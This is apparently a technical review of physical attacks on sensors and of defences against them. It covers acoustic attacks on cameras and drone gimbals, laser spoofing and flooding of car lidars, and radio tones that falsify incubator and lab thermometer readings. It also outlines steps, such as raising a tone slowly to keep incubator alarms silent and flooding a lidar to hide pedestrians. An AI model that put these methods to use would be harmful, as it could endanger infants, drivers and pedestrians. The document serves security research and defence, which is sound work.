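Hiding objects may not require queries. In a preliminary trial, Ji and colleagues applied Photoshop blur filters at random settings, and a medium blur made the detector miss a car it had previously found with 99.7 percent confidence. A model-agnostic attacker could simply blur the picture as heavily as possible. But the team shows only selected examples of random blur and gives no success rate, so we can't tell from these results how much the queries contributed. Queries probably matter more for creating a particular object, since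 few random blurs would cause a patch of road to be detected as a truck.

### Cameras, drones and headsets since 2025

A test from June 2026, described in *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren et al., 2026), comes closer to a model-agnostic attack on a camera. The researchers exposed a webcam to low-frequency sound while it filmed 100 test pictures on a monitor. They looked for frequencies that visibly distorted the video, without using the object detector's output. The webcam has no stabiliser, but they think its light autofocus lens could vibrate. In two frequency bands, the detection rate of YOLO11, a current object detector, fell by almost 10 percent. The detector missed some objects, mislabelled others and found a few that were not there.

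This effect is much smaller than in *Poltergeist*, even though the webcam was bolted to the loudspeaker, which is ideal for the attacker. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues argue that low sounds could work from further away than ultrasound because they lose less energy in air and bend around obstacles. Their test provides no evidence about range, however, because the vibration could pass straight from the speaker into the camera.

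The strongest recent result is an attack on drones that film and follow a person or vehicle. The camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the view steady. Tracking software finds the target in each new frame, often by assuming that it has moved only slightly since the last one. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to turn the gimbal so that the tracker would confuse the target with another person or vehicle nearby.

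1. The attacker buys an identical gimbal and measures how it moves in response to different sounds.
2. During the attack, the attacker's own sensors locate the drone, the real target and the decoy.
3. A substitute tracker on the attacker's computer estimates what the drone's tracker will do next.
4. The attacker chooses sounds that should push the camera towards the decoy. If the gimbal starts to drift the wrong way, the attacker shifts the sound wave by half a cycle, which reverses the false rotation.

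The last step handles clock drift, because the attacker observes the gimbal's direction and corrects it without needing to know when the gyroscope takes its samples. In simulations with two gimbals and five trackers, the attack succeeded in 93.6 percent of trials. The tracker switched to the decoy in 75.0 percent and lost its target in 18.6 percent. Across bench and flight tests on a commercial drone, the attack succeeded 95.5 percent of the time.

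This is a transfer attack because it uses a substitute tracker. The attacker needs no access to the drone's video or software, but in the main scenario they have already attached a small sound source and a motion sensor to the drone, perhaps while posing as a maintenance technician. Someone with that much access could sabotage the drone in simpler ways, although making it track the wrong target would be harder to recognise as sabotage. Li and colleagues assume an open space with no other objects nearby and leave crowded scenes to future work.

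Precise control is still difficult in other products. In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied headsets that track the wearer's position by combining cameras with motion sensors. They first added constant false accelerations to a recording of a walk of about four metres. An error of 2.1 m/s² put the software's final position about 1.1 metres off, and 4.1 m/s² put it about 1.8 metres off. Above 6.1 m/s², the motion data conflicted so strongly with the images that the software reset its position to the starting point.

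Huang and colleagues write that such constant errors are hard to produce in a real headset, partly because the sensor sits inside the housing and the attacker does not know the phase. In physical attacks on a HoloLens 2, they reproduced the reset and a small drift, but not the large, steady displacement from the simulation. A crude attack was therefore enough to disrupt the headset, even though its cameras were working correctly.

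### Sampling at random times

Trippel and colleagues proposed two defences that change when the converter takes its samples. One, randomised sampling, delays each sample by a random amount of up to one cycle of the resonant vibration, so the samples no longer fall at the same point in the mass's swing.

In an invented example, the fall detector's real acceleration is 1 m/s², and a 1,000 Hz vibration adds a wave that swings between +2 and −2 m/s². If the detector samples at regular intervals that always land on the wave's peak, every reading is 3 m/s². The defence adds a random delay of 0 to 1 ms, the length of one cycle, before each sample, so the readings fall at different points in the wave.

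| Delay after the peak | False part | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | +1.62 | 2.62 |
| 0.3 ms | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 ms | −1.62 | −0.62 |
| 0.9 ms | +1.62 | 2.62 |

The average is 1.25, much closer to the real value of 1 than the steady 3. The real acceleration survives because it hardly changes within a millisecond. For a false wave of size $A$ and $N$ readings, the typical error of the average is

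$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{2N}},$$

which is about 0.7 for four readings, so this example was a lucky one, and 0.2 for 50.

The main drawback is the averaging. The fall detector needs half a second to take fifty readings, and averaging over that time erases a 2 Hz movement and weakens most faster ones. The classifier would lose much of its signal band, which extends to 20 Hz. Sampling more often would avoid some of this loss but use more power. Without averaging, the attacker cannot produce a steady false reading, but the classifier receives noise instead, which may be enough for a disrupting attack.

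Trippel and colleagues' rule for sensors with several resonant frequencies seems to be wrong. It sets the maximum delay to one cycle of the frequencies' least common multiple. For resonances at 2,000 and 3,000 Hz, that is one cycle of 6,000 Hz, or a sixth of a millisecond. This covers only a third of a 2,000 Hz cycle, so the false parts would not cancel on average. The delay should range over a time that contains whole cycles of both frequencies, which in this case is one millisecond.

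### Sampling in opposite pairs

Out-of-phase sampling averages two samples taken half a resonant cycle apart. In the example, the second sample comes 0.5 ms after the first, when the false wave has gone from +2 to −2. The readings are 3 and −1, which average to the true value, 1. *WALNUT* describes the samples in its experiment as a whole cycle apart, which would not cancel the false wave, but this is probably a mistake, since the paper's formula uses half a cycle.

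This method needs only two samples per reading and no long average, so it preserves quick movements. In return, the designer has to know the resonant frequency. If the delay suits a frequency $F_0$ and the attacker uses $F$, the share of the false wave that remains is

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{F}{F_0}\right)\right| .$$

This is zero when the frequencies match and about 16 percent when $F$ is 10 percent too high. One of the two accelerometers used to test the defence resonated over a range whose highest frequency was three times its lowest. With the delay set for the middle of that range, about 71 percent of a vibration at the lowest frequency would remain. An adaptive attacker could look for such a frequency, whereas random delays over a full cycle leave no similarly predictable weakness.

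Trippel and colleagues tested both defences on two accelerometers, and both weakened the false signals. They present the defences as software updates for products already in use, but the software must control when the converter takes each sample. The defences therefore generally can't be used on digital sensors, whose converter is inside the chip. Of the 15 models they found open to biasing, 13 were digital, and the other two were the accelerometers used to test the defences.

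Randomised sampling might also protect a camera gimbal. *Banshee* depends on a false rotation that keeps its direction long enough for the attacker to observe and correct it, and random timing would prevent that. The remaining noise could still shake the camera and blur the picture.

### Why neither method restores a saturated sensor

Both methods work only if the false part of the signal is still a wave when it reaches the converter. In an output control attack, the amplifier has already clipped the wave unevenly, and the filter has smoothed the result into a constant. If that constant is 2, the fall detector reads 3 instead of 1 at every moment. Samples taken at random times or in opposite pairs all contain the same error, so averaging them doesn't remove it.

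Subtracting the error would require knowing its size, and clipping destroys the information needed to calculate it. Barua and Al Faruque say more generally that nobody can recover the exact input to a saturated sensor once its output is flat.

The defence therefore has to act before or inside the amplifier. Trippel and colleagues suggest either using an amplifier with a wider range, which takes more space and power, or adding a filter in front of the amplifier to remove the resonant frequency. Foam around the sensor can block some of the sound, but phones and implants have little room for it.

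## Laser pulses that lidar mistakes for echoes

A lidar sends out a short pulse of infrared laser light and times how long the light takes to come back. An attacker can imitate this returning light, called an echo, with another laser. If the false pulse arrives while the lidar is detecting echoes, the lidar may report an object where there is none or miss a real one.

If an echo returns after a time $t$, the object is at the distance

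$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. Light covers 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so an echo that takes 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away. The lidar normally keeps only the strongest peak after each pulse, which gives one point in a known direction. Thousands of such points form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings.

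An object detector searches the point cloud for cars, people and other objects and puts a box around each one. Some detectors divide the space into small cells and summarise the points in each, some work on the points directly, and others do both. A nearby car produces about 2,000 points, but a distant or half-hidden one produces far fewer, so a useful detector must also recognise sparse patterns.

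A lidar can use an optical filter to block light at wavelengths other than its own, such as most sunlight. The false pulses in this attack are in-band, meaning they have the same wavelength as the lidar's own pulses, so the filter can't block them without also blocking the real echoes.

### Adding points and hiding objects

To create a false point at 10 metres, an attacker must make a pulse reach the lidar 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. The lidar's pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to reach an attacker 30 metres away, so an attacker at that distance who waits for it is too late. An immediate reply would create a point at 30 metres, the attacker's own position. The first published attack, in 2015, replayed the lidar's pulses in this way and so could not create points closer than the attacker.

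To create a closer object, the attacker must predict when the lidar will fire. The attacker picks up earlier pulses with a light detector and works out the next ones from the lidar's firing pattern. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, call such attacks white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the lidar, not the object detector.

Early attackers had to exploit flaws in the detector because they could create only a few false points. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) first tested false points on Baidu's Apollo driving software without using the detector's parameters, then used the detector itself to compute where to put them. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) described an attack that worked without access to the detector and used at most 200 points. Sato and colleagues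 later improved the optics and electronics and created more than 6,000 points, enough to copy a whole car, so the attack no longer needed a flaw in the classifier.

To hide an object, the attacker moves the object's points elsewhere. With precise timing, they can move the points so close to the lidar that it discards them as unreliable. They can also flood the lidar with pulses so that the points land at random distances, which doesn't require precise timing.

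| Attack | Knowledge of the lidar's timing | Knowledge of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| A few false points fitted to the detector | precise | parameters |
| A complete false car | precise | none |
| Moving an object's points too close to count | precise | none |
| Flooding the lidar with pulses | none | none |

### What Sato and colleagues found in nine lidars

In a 2024 security conference paper, Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars, three from the first generation and six newer ones. Five of the newer models fire at randomised times, and one uses a pulse fingerprint to help it recognise its own echoes. The team used pretrained detectors: five designs trained on one dataset, and versions of one of these designs, PointPillars, trained on four other datasets.

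The next table gives their indoor results for seven of the lidars. Each percentage is the share of points that the attack removed within the sector it reached.

| Lidar | Protection | False points created | Real points removed by a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 5,358 (78%) |
| VLP-32c | none | 9,711 | 8,778 (72%) |
| OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | 28 (44%) |
| Helios | random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 (25%) |
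| Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 (80%) |
| L515 | random timing | 321 | about 206,000 (91%) |
| XT32 | fingerprint | 113 | 113 (2%) |

The VLP-16, which nearly all earlier studies had used, was the only lidar on which the attacker could choose where to put each point. The VLP-32c has no deliberate protection, but it fires two lasers at once, so a false pulse reaches both receivers and creates a pair of false points at the same distance. The low figures for the OS1-32 aren't evidence that random timing protected it, because that lidar uses an unusual wavelength and the team had no matching laser.

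### How random firing times scatter a false car

Timing randomisation works much like the random sampling proposed for accelerometers.

1. The lidar adds a small random delay before each pulse and records when it actually fires.
2. It measures a real echo from that moment, so the delay does not affect the distance.
3. The attacker predicts the wrong firing time, so the false echo arrives too early or too late.

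Suppose the attacker wants a point at 10 metres, but the lidar fires 20 nanoseconds earlier than predicted. The false pulse then arrives 87 nanoseconds after the firing instead of 67, and the point appears at 13 metres. If the next firing is 20 nanoseconds late, the next point appears at 7 metres. Each point has its own error, so the points of the false car spread along the lidar's line of sight.

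In simulations, the five detector designs detected an undisturbed false car in 80 to 100 percent of cases. With timing errors modelled on the newer lidars, the average fell to between 16 and 34 percent, depending on the design. The rate also depended heavily on the training data. PointPillars detected the false car despite the timing errors in 90 percent of cases when trained on the Lyft dataset and in every case when trained on nuScenes. These two versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which also made them harder to trick into missing a real car.

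Sato and colleagues recommend making the random delays as large as possible, but their results do not show a steady benefit. Against PointPillars trained on the main dataset, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time with the smallest timing errors and 60 percent with the largest. This may be because they counted any detected object that overlapped the intended position as a success. Widely scattered points could trigger such a detection without looking much like the planned car.

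The simulated errors also seem to be twice as large as they should be. For the Helios, the paper gives a typical timing variation of 5 nanoseconds, which moves a point by 0.75 metres under the formula above, but its simulations use 1.5 metres. Weak randomisation may therefore scatter a false car less than it does in the simulations.

### Why a flood still hides a real car

In a flood, the attacker sends pulses more often than the lidar does, so at least one arrives after every firing. If the attacker's pulses are a time $T$ apart, one of them arrives at time $t_a$ and the lidar fires at time $t_0$, a simple model of the false distance is

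$$d_{\text{false}} = \frac{c}{2}\,\big[(t_a - t_0) \bmod T\big].$$

The bracketed term is the time from the lidar's firing to the next attack pulse. The attacker does not know $t_0$, so this time is equally likely to be anything from zero to $T$. This stays true if the lidar adds a random delay to $t_0$, so the delay does not disrupt a flood of pulses as it can disrupt an attack that relies on precise timing.

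The real echo still reaches the receiver, but the lidar discards it because only the strongest peak becomes a point, and the attacker's direct beam is usually brighter than light scattered back from a car. The detector then receives scattered points instead of the shape of a car. In an outdoor test, the flood of pulses hid five real vehicles from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

A few missed detections do not always cause a crash, so Sato and colleagues also simulated driving. Apollo drove towards a stationary car at 40 km/h, ten times for each setting. If the flood began at least 18 metres away, Apollo crashed in every run with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the randomised Helios. If the flood began at 10 metres, at most one run in ten ended in a crash. With the fingerprinted XT32, there were no crashes at any distance.

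### Pulse fingerprints

The maker of the XT32 has not published how its fingerprint works, but the researchers' measurements suggest the following steps.

1. For each measurement, the lidar sends two pulses separated by a gap that varies.
2. A real object reflects both, so the echoes have the same gap.
3. The lidar accepts the echoes only if their gap matches, within a small tolerance.

A flood can still match the gap by accident. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), estimate the chance as

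$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right),$$

where $T_\alpha$ is the tolerance and $T_A$ the time between attack pulses. If the tolerance is a fifth of that time, about one measurement in five is falsified. Once the pulses are closer together than the tolerance, every measurement is.

In the 2023 simulations, the XT32's fingerprint was much better at protecting real cars than at rejecting false ones. About 100 false points got past it. A nearby car keeps most of its shape after losing 100 points, but 100 false points arranged like a car were often enough for a detector to report one. The false-car result assumes that the points that got through landed where the attacker wanted them.

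Sending pulses faster overheats the attacker's laser and weakens its light, which at first protected the fingerprinted lidars. The 2025 team avoided this problem by sending dense pulses only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. The attacker must then know roughly where the lidar is scanning, but still needs no knowledge of the detector. In a sector wide enough to cover most road objects, the method removed 96 percent of the XT32's points and all of the points from the AT128, another fingerprinted lidar. An ordinary flood had removed at most about 20 percent. On a third model, the Mid-360, the ordinary flood already worked.

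A longer code would be harder to match, but eye safety limits how much light a lidar can send out. With $N$ pulses per measurement, each can have only $1/N$ of the power, and the lidar's range falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. Four pulses would halve the range. Sato and colleagues suggest codes that need fewer pulses, or a wavelength that the eye tolerates better.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

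The 2025 team also tested whether an attacker could keep a laser aimed at a moving car. A person drove the car on a private road. The attack device and a pedestrian stood ten metres apart, each two metres from the lane. The device aimed automatically at the lidar on the car's roof from up to 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the detector missed the pedestrian, both in the attacks at 60 km/h and in runs without an attack. The attack was an ordinary flood for the Horizon, which has random timing, and the concentrated flood for the fingerprinted AT128.

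| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100 | 24 | 100 | 0 |
| 50–60 m | 100 | 6 | 100 | 0 |
| 40–50 m | 100 | 11 | 100 | 30 |
| 30–40 m | 100 | 0 | 87 | 47 |
| 20–30 m | 96 | 0 | 50 | 51 |
| 10–20 m | 85 | 0 | 72 | 50 |

The Horizon result is strong evidence that the attack is dangerous. The paper gives a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, and the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was that close. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack.

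The AT128 result is less clear because, between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. The researchers attribute the drop in the attack's success at this distance to their receiver sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's light, but the detector was also unreliable without the attack. The attack made a clear difference further away, and a car that first detects a pedestrian at 30 metres has only about half a second to react at this speed.

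The team then attacked a vehicle driving itself with Autoware.ai software. At 5 km/h, the vehicle normally stopped seven metres before an inflatable mock car, but it hit the mock car when the team flooded its lidar with laser pulses. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Because the speeds were low and the lidar, a VLP-32c, has neither random timing nor a fingerprint, these tests do not show that a newer self-driving car would crash at speed. A car that also compared its lidar with cameras might have noticed the obstacle.

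*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes laser spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aim and timing. The road tests weaken that argument, since the aiming system followed a car at 60 km/h and flooding the lidar with pulses needs no precise timing. However, the tests relied on a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

### Looking for missing shadows

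A solid object blocks the laser, so it leaves a shadow in the point cloud, an area behind it with no points. A detector can check for this shadow to help tell whether an object is real. If a supposed car consists of 60 false points, most of the beams that a real car would block pass through that space and hit the road or a wall behind it.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* proposed two defences against false objects, CARLO and SVF. A later defence, Shadow-Catcher, checks for false shadows. According to Sato and colleagues, all three assume that an attacker cannot create enough precisely placed points to imitate a real object. That assumption no longer holds on the VLP-16. Each false echo replaces the real one in the same direction, so a complete false car also removes the points behind it, creating its own shadow. These defences may still help on lidars with random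 timing, where the attacker can't place points precisely.

A flood is easier to notice because it leaves scattered points that look like static. A car could respond by slowing down, as the 2025 team suggests, but detecting the flood doesn't show what it hides. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) also addresses how to detect these attacks.

A vehicle can also use lidar to estimate its own position by matching each scan to earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false points to shift this estimate, even in streets and buildings with many landmarks. Their defence compares the estimate with the movement recorded by motion sensors. If the lidar shows a shift that the motion sensors did not record, the vehicle can treat the lidar as unreliable. This check depends on the accuracy of the motion sensors, which sound can disturb.

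None of the timing defences would stop an attacker who uses the lidar's own light. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to redirect the beams, which can add objects to the lidar's view or remove them. The returning pulses would presumably have the right timing and fingerprint, because the lidar sent them. The researchers tested the effect on driving in a simulator, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a real road.

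### Recovering the real echoes

Software that receives only the point cloud cannot reverse a flooding attack, because the lidar has already discarded the weaker real echoes. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) used the full waveform, a record of all the light received after each pulse, before any echoes are discarded. Many modern lidars fire several lasers at once and detect the echoes with several receivers. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so it produces the same pulses in every receiver. Real echoes differ between receivers because each laser hits a different spot.

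In simulated attacks, averaging the waveforms and subtracting the average from each restored at most 46 percent of points to within half a metre of their true position, because some attack pulses remained and the averaging weakened the real echoes. The team also trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to mark the attack pulses and delete them. With at least four receivers, it restored 83 to 90 percent of points, compared with about 3 percent without a defence. With one receiver, it restored 68 to 73 percent, which means much of the benefit comes from the waveform itself.

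The researchers then flooded a prototype lidar, built with a major supplier, with false pulses. PULSAR-Net recovered 92 percent of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73 percent when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. The network had been trained only on simulated attacks, which makes the result more convincing. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about PULSAR-Net and tried to make the false pulses look like ordinary echoes. PULSAR-Net needs the waveform, which lidars usually discard after finding its peak, so a carmaker would need the lidar manufacturer's help to add this defence to an existing model.

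## Radio tones that shift temperature and touch readings

An attacker can disturb a thermometer with a radio wave of one frequency and constant strength. The amplifier turns this tone into a steady error, so the thermometer reads too high or too low for as long as the tone lasts. This is much simpler than attacking lidar, which takes a great many pulses that some attackers have to time to within nanoseconds.

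### How a steady tone becomes a constant offset

An amplifier's squared term adds a constant offset to the output even when the carrier has no signal on it. In a thermometer, this happens mainly in the amplifier's first transistors. Many thermometers use a thermistor, a resistor whose resistance changes with temperature. The circuit gets only a weak voltage from it, so the amplifier has to be sensitive.

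In one common type of transistor, the current grows exponentially with the input voltage. If $I$ is the resting current and the tone adds $V\cos\Omega t$ to the input, the current becomes

$$I\,e^{(V/V_T)\cos\Omega t} \approx I\left(1 + \frac{V}{V_T}\cos\Omega t + \frac{V^2}{2V_T^2}\cos^2\Omega t\right),$$

where $V_T$ is about 25.7 millivolts at 25 °C. Only the squared term changes the average current, which rises by

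$$\Delta I = \left(\frac{V}{V_T}\right)^2\frac{I}{4}.$$

Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, used this formula to explain how radio waves can control a thermometer's reading. Through an effect called rectification, a 5-millivolt tone raises the current by about 1 percent, and a 10-millivolt tone raises it by about 4 percent.

The attacker controls the size of the error with the tone's strength and the direction of the error with its frequency. Tu and colleagues found that some frequencies raised the reading and others lowered it. This kind of amplifier subtracts one input from the other, so the direction probably depends on which input picks up more of the tone.

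A patient's temperature changes over minutes, so its signal band lies close to zero frequency, and the constant offset has a frequency of exactly zero. The filter after the amplifier usually removes the 50 or 60 Hz hum of the mains supply but lets the offset through, and a filter that blocked constant signals would also block the temperature. A filter before the amplifier can weaken the tone while its frequency is still high, but Tu and colleagues warn that small differences between the two input wires let some of it through.

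A constant offset also requires the attacker to control amplitude precisely, but not timing, so the clock drift that spoils some attacks on accelerometers makes no difference. Jiang and colleagues compare the difficulty of radio attacks partly by how precisely the attacker must control timing and amplitude.

### Heating and cooling an infant incubator

Newborn babies regulate their temperature poorly, so an incubator can hold a baby's skin at a preset temperature, usually between 36.0 and 36.5 °C, by reading a thermistor on the abdomen and adjusting the heating. Tu and colleagues aimed an antenna at the control panel of an Air-Shields Isolette C100 incubator. Aluminium panels shield the incubator's case, but the control panel, sensor sockets and air holes leave gaps.

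From one metre away, radio tones could raise the skin reading by 8.5 °C or lower it by 4.3 °C. From two metres, the shifts were 4.2 and 1.8 °C. The shifts roughly halved, although they should have dropped to a quarter because radio power in open space falls with the square of the distance. Reflections in the room may explain part of this. In the tests, the offset also grew more slowly at high power, which would limit the shift at close range. From the next room, through a 15 cm wall, the tones raised the reading by 3.4 °C or lowered it by 4.5 °C.

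The incubator responds in the opposite direction to the false reading. If the tone adds an error $e$, the controller heats or cools until the reading matches the preset temperature $T_{\text{set}}$, and the real temperature settles at

$$T = T_{\text{set}} - e .$$

A reading that is two degrees too low therefore leads to a real temperature two degrees too high.

Three alarms should have prevented this. One sounds if the skin reading differs from the preset temperature by more than 1 °C, another if a separate sensor finds the air above 38.5 °C, and the third if a probe is disconnected or short-circuited. An attacker can get past the first alarm by increasing the tone slowly. Suppose the preset temperature is 36 °C and the tone lowers the reading to 35.2 °C. The difference is too small to trigger the alarm, and the incubator warms up until the reading returns to 36 °C, when the real temperature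 is 36.8 °C. The attacker can then repeatedly lower the reading by another 0.8 °C.

The team heated the cabin to 38.5 °C from 1.9 metres away in less than ten minutes. From one metre away, they cooled it from 36 to 29 °C, with the temperature falling below 32 °C after about half an hour. No alarm sounded in either test.

The separate air sensor provided some protection, because the attackers had to stop heating at its upper limit. No alarm covered a cold cabin, so the cooling continued until the cabin was close to room temperature. A minimum-temperature alarm on the air sensor would probably have detected this. The same kind of attack shifted the incubator's air reading by only about 1.5 °C, even from 20 cm away.

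These are cabin temperatures, and a baby's body would follow them more slowly. The incubator also normally allows an air temperature of 38.5 °C, but this is dangerous if the air stays that hot while the baby is already too warm. Nurses usually measure a newborn's temperature every four hours, or every 30 to 60 minutes if it is unstable, so harm could occur between checks.

Tu and colleagues assume that the attacker tunes the tone while watching the display or a heating light, and then no longer needs to watch. Buying the same incubator would help the attacker prepare, but some tuning on site would probably still be necessary because the best frequency moved slightly whenever the team changed the distance.

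### Other thermometers, scales and a pH meter

The team found the same weakness in several other instruments that amplify a small sensor voltage.

| Instrument | Distance | Largest reported rise | Largest reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator, skin reading | 1 m | 8.5 °C | 4.3 °C |
| Fisherbrand thermometer with alarm | 0.5 m | 23 °C | 6 °C |
| Laboratory oven | 1 m | 5.6 °C | not given |
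| Escali laboratory scale | 0.5 m | 13.9 g | 7 g |
| Apera pH meter | 0.5 m | 0.42 pH | not given |

Hospitals and laboratories use thermometers like the one in the table to monitor stored vaccines. An attacker could keep a thermometer's alarm silent while the vaccines spoil, or make staff throw away good ones.

Adding a second thermometer does not necessarily expose the attack. In one industrial test chamber, the tone shifted the readings of two sensors in much the same way, even though they were in different places and one was behind a metal panel. A program that compared the readings would have found that they agreed.

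The circuit around a sensor seems to matter more than the type of sensor. The team could not use radio to stably shift the reading of a platinum resistance thermometer connected to one amplifier board. But they raised the reading of a consumer temperature controller, which also used a resistance thermometer, by 32.9 °C from two metres away.

### Why a thermostat matters to a classifier

None of these controllers is a learned classifier. The incubator compares the temperature reading with a preset value and adjusts the heating. The tone changes the reading before any program receives it, so a neural network in place of the thermostat would get the same false temperature. The incubator's alarms already act as simple classifiers, because they sort readings into acceptable and unacceptable.

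A learned classifier could still make the attack harder or easier. An attacker can learn from the incubator's manual how far each step can go before an alarm sounds, but a learned model has no printed limit. A model that also received the heater's power could detect that the incubator was heating hard while the skin reading stayed the same. Tu and colleagues doubt that such checks would be reliable, because they need a detailed model of normal behaviour and may miss a gradual change.

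A classifier that uses only the differences between successive readings would be unaffected by a constant offset, since subtraction removes it. The tone would create a false change only when it started, stopped or varied. This approach works for tasks such as detecting sudden movement, but not for deciding whether a baby is too hot.

### A false touch on a robot's fingertip

Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) did use a learned classifier in *Phantom Force*, which tested an attack on a robot fingertip. The fingertip's Hall-effect sensor measures force through changes in a magnetic field. The researchers pressed calibration weights onto the fingertip, recorded the force in three dimensions and trained a random forest to tell the weights apart. A random forest takes a vote among decision trees, each of which sorts the input by checking whether particular numbers exceed learned thresholds.

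The team looked for a frequency that disturbed the sensor and then transmitted a steady tone. They did not use the forest to design the tone, so the attack was model-agnostic.

| Measure | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of the forest's answers that were right) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Recall (share of the recordings it recognised) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Measured force divided by real force | 1.00 | 9.20 |
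| Agreement in direction (1 is perfect) | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The paper gives no separate accuracy figure, but a recall of zero means the forest made no correct predictions. This is strange because a forest can predict only weights it was trained on, so if the tone had made it predict the same weight every time, it would still have been right for that weight. Kong and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the false readings, which lay far outside the training data, but they do not say how many weights or recordings they used.

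The force ratio also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.90. Either a constant offset or an unstable disturbance could produce this variation. For example, a constant false force of 2 newtons in the same direction as the weight would make a 0.2-newton weight seem 11 times as heavy and a 2-newton weight only twice as heavy. The paper does not trace how the tone becomes a false force, so rectification is only a plausible explanation.

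The emitter was less than a centimetre from the fingertip, and the team tested only one type of touch sensor. They leave the attack's range, its power requirements and other sensor types to future work.

Kong and colleagues also simulated a robot holding an object with a force of about 35 newtons. At the moment of the attack, the simulated reading dropped almost to zero. They expect a robot to respond by tightening its grip and perhaps crushing the object, but the simulation kept the real force constant, so it did not include that response. The physical test gives little support for this scenario, because on average the tone made the force seem larger. A robot reacting to that error would loosen its grip and might drop the object.

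A simple limit on plausible values should easily catch force readings that are nine times too large. A half-degree shift in an incubator's temperature reading is harder to detect because the shifted reading is still a normal temperature.

### Switching the sensor off at secret moments

*Detection of Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Sensor Systems* (Zhang and Rasmussen, 2020) proposed a check that can catch false readings that look normal. A thermistor produces a voltage only while the device powers it, so when the device switches the power off, the reading should be zero or another known value. Any other reading must come from interference. The earlier *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) also used secret challenges, but only for sensors that emit their own signal.

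Zhang (2022), in *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems*, describes the method in detail.

1. The device divides each measurement into $n$ short cycles.
2. In every cycle, the sensor is on for one half and off for the other. A secret random pattern decides which half comes first.
3. The device checks that all the "off" readings are zero, apart from noise.
4. It also checks that all the "on" readings are equal, because the temperature cannot change noticeably in such a short time.
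5. If either check fails, it discards the measurement.

The amplifier has to stay on even when the sensor is off. If both were off, the amplifier would stop turning the tone into an offset, and the "off" readings would look normal during an attack.

A continuous tone also appears in readings taken while the sensor is off. An attacker could avoid this by transmitting only while the sensor is on, but would have to guess the on-off pattern. In the following invented example, the sensor gives 0.50 volts, and the attacker wants to raise this to 0.60 volts in all four cycles.

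| Cycle | Sensor on | Attacker transmits | "On" reading | "Off" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first half | first half | 0.60 V | 0 V |
| 2 | first half | first half | 0.60 V | 0 V |
| 3 | second half | first half | 0.50 V | 0.10 V |
| 4 | second half | second half | 0.60 V | 0 V |

The wrong guess in the third cycle fails both checks. The chance of guessing all $n$ cycles correctly is

$$\frac{1}{2^n},$$

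which is 1 in 16 for four cycles and 1 in 1,024 for ten. Even four cycles would protect an incubator well. Zhang's thermistor test ran 20 cycles a second, so a four-cycle measurement took a fifth of a second. Ten minutes of heating would require 3,000 correct guesses in a row, each with a chance of 1 in 16. This holds only if the device picks a new pattern for every measurement.

In the test, a tone raised the temperature reading by about 13 °C from a distance of one centimetre. The check detected the continuous tone in all 100 measurements. Zhang then simulated a guessing attacker by tossing a coin for each cycle and combining recordings made with and without the tone. The check detected 93 of 100 attempts, compared with a theoretical 93.75. It raised no false alarms in 100 undisturbed measurements, but these take only 20 seconds, so they provide little evidence of how often false alarms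 would occur in a ward over a month.

### What the check costs

The sensor is off for half of every cycle, so the device loses half its measuring time. It loses a little more because Zhang also discards the samples taken while the sensor is switching. In a test with a microphone, each cycle had 16 samples. Eight fell in the "off" half and two at the edges of the "on" half, which left six that measured sound.

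This is easy for a thermometer. For faster signals, the converter must take at least four samples for each cycle of the highest frequency in the signal band, twice the usual minimum. The protection is also weaker, because the real signal may change between "on" readings, so the device can no longer require them to be equal. An attacker who alters only one reading then has a one-half chance of going unnoticed, though a single false reading often does little damage. The chance of altering $k$ readings unnoticed is $1/2^k$.

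Some sensors have no power supply to switch off. A thermocouple, for example, produces its own voltage from a difference in temperature. The designer can put a switch between the thermocouple and its wire, but the switch has to be within a few millimetres of the sensor. A switch at the other end would disconnect the wire that picks up the radio tone, and the "off" readings would again show no sign of the tone.

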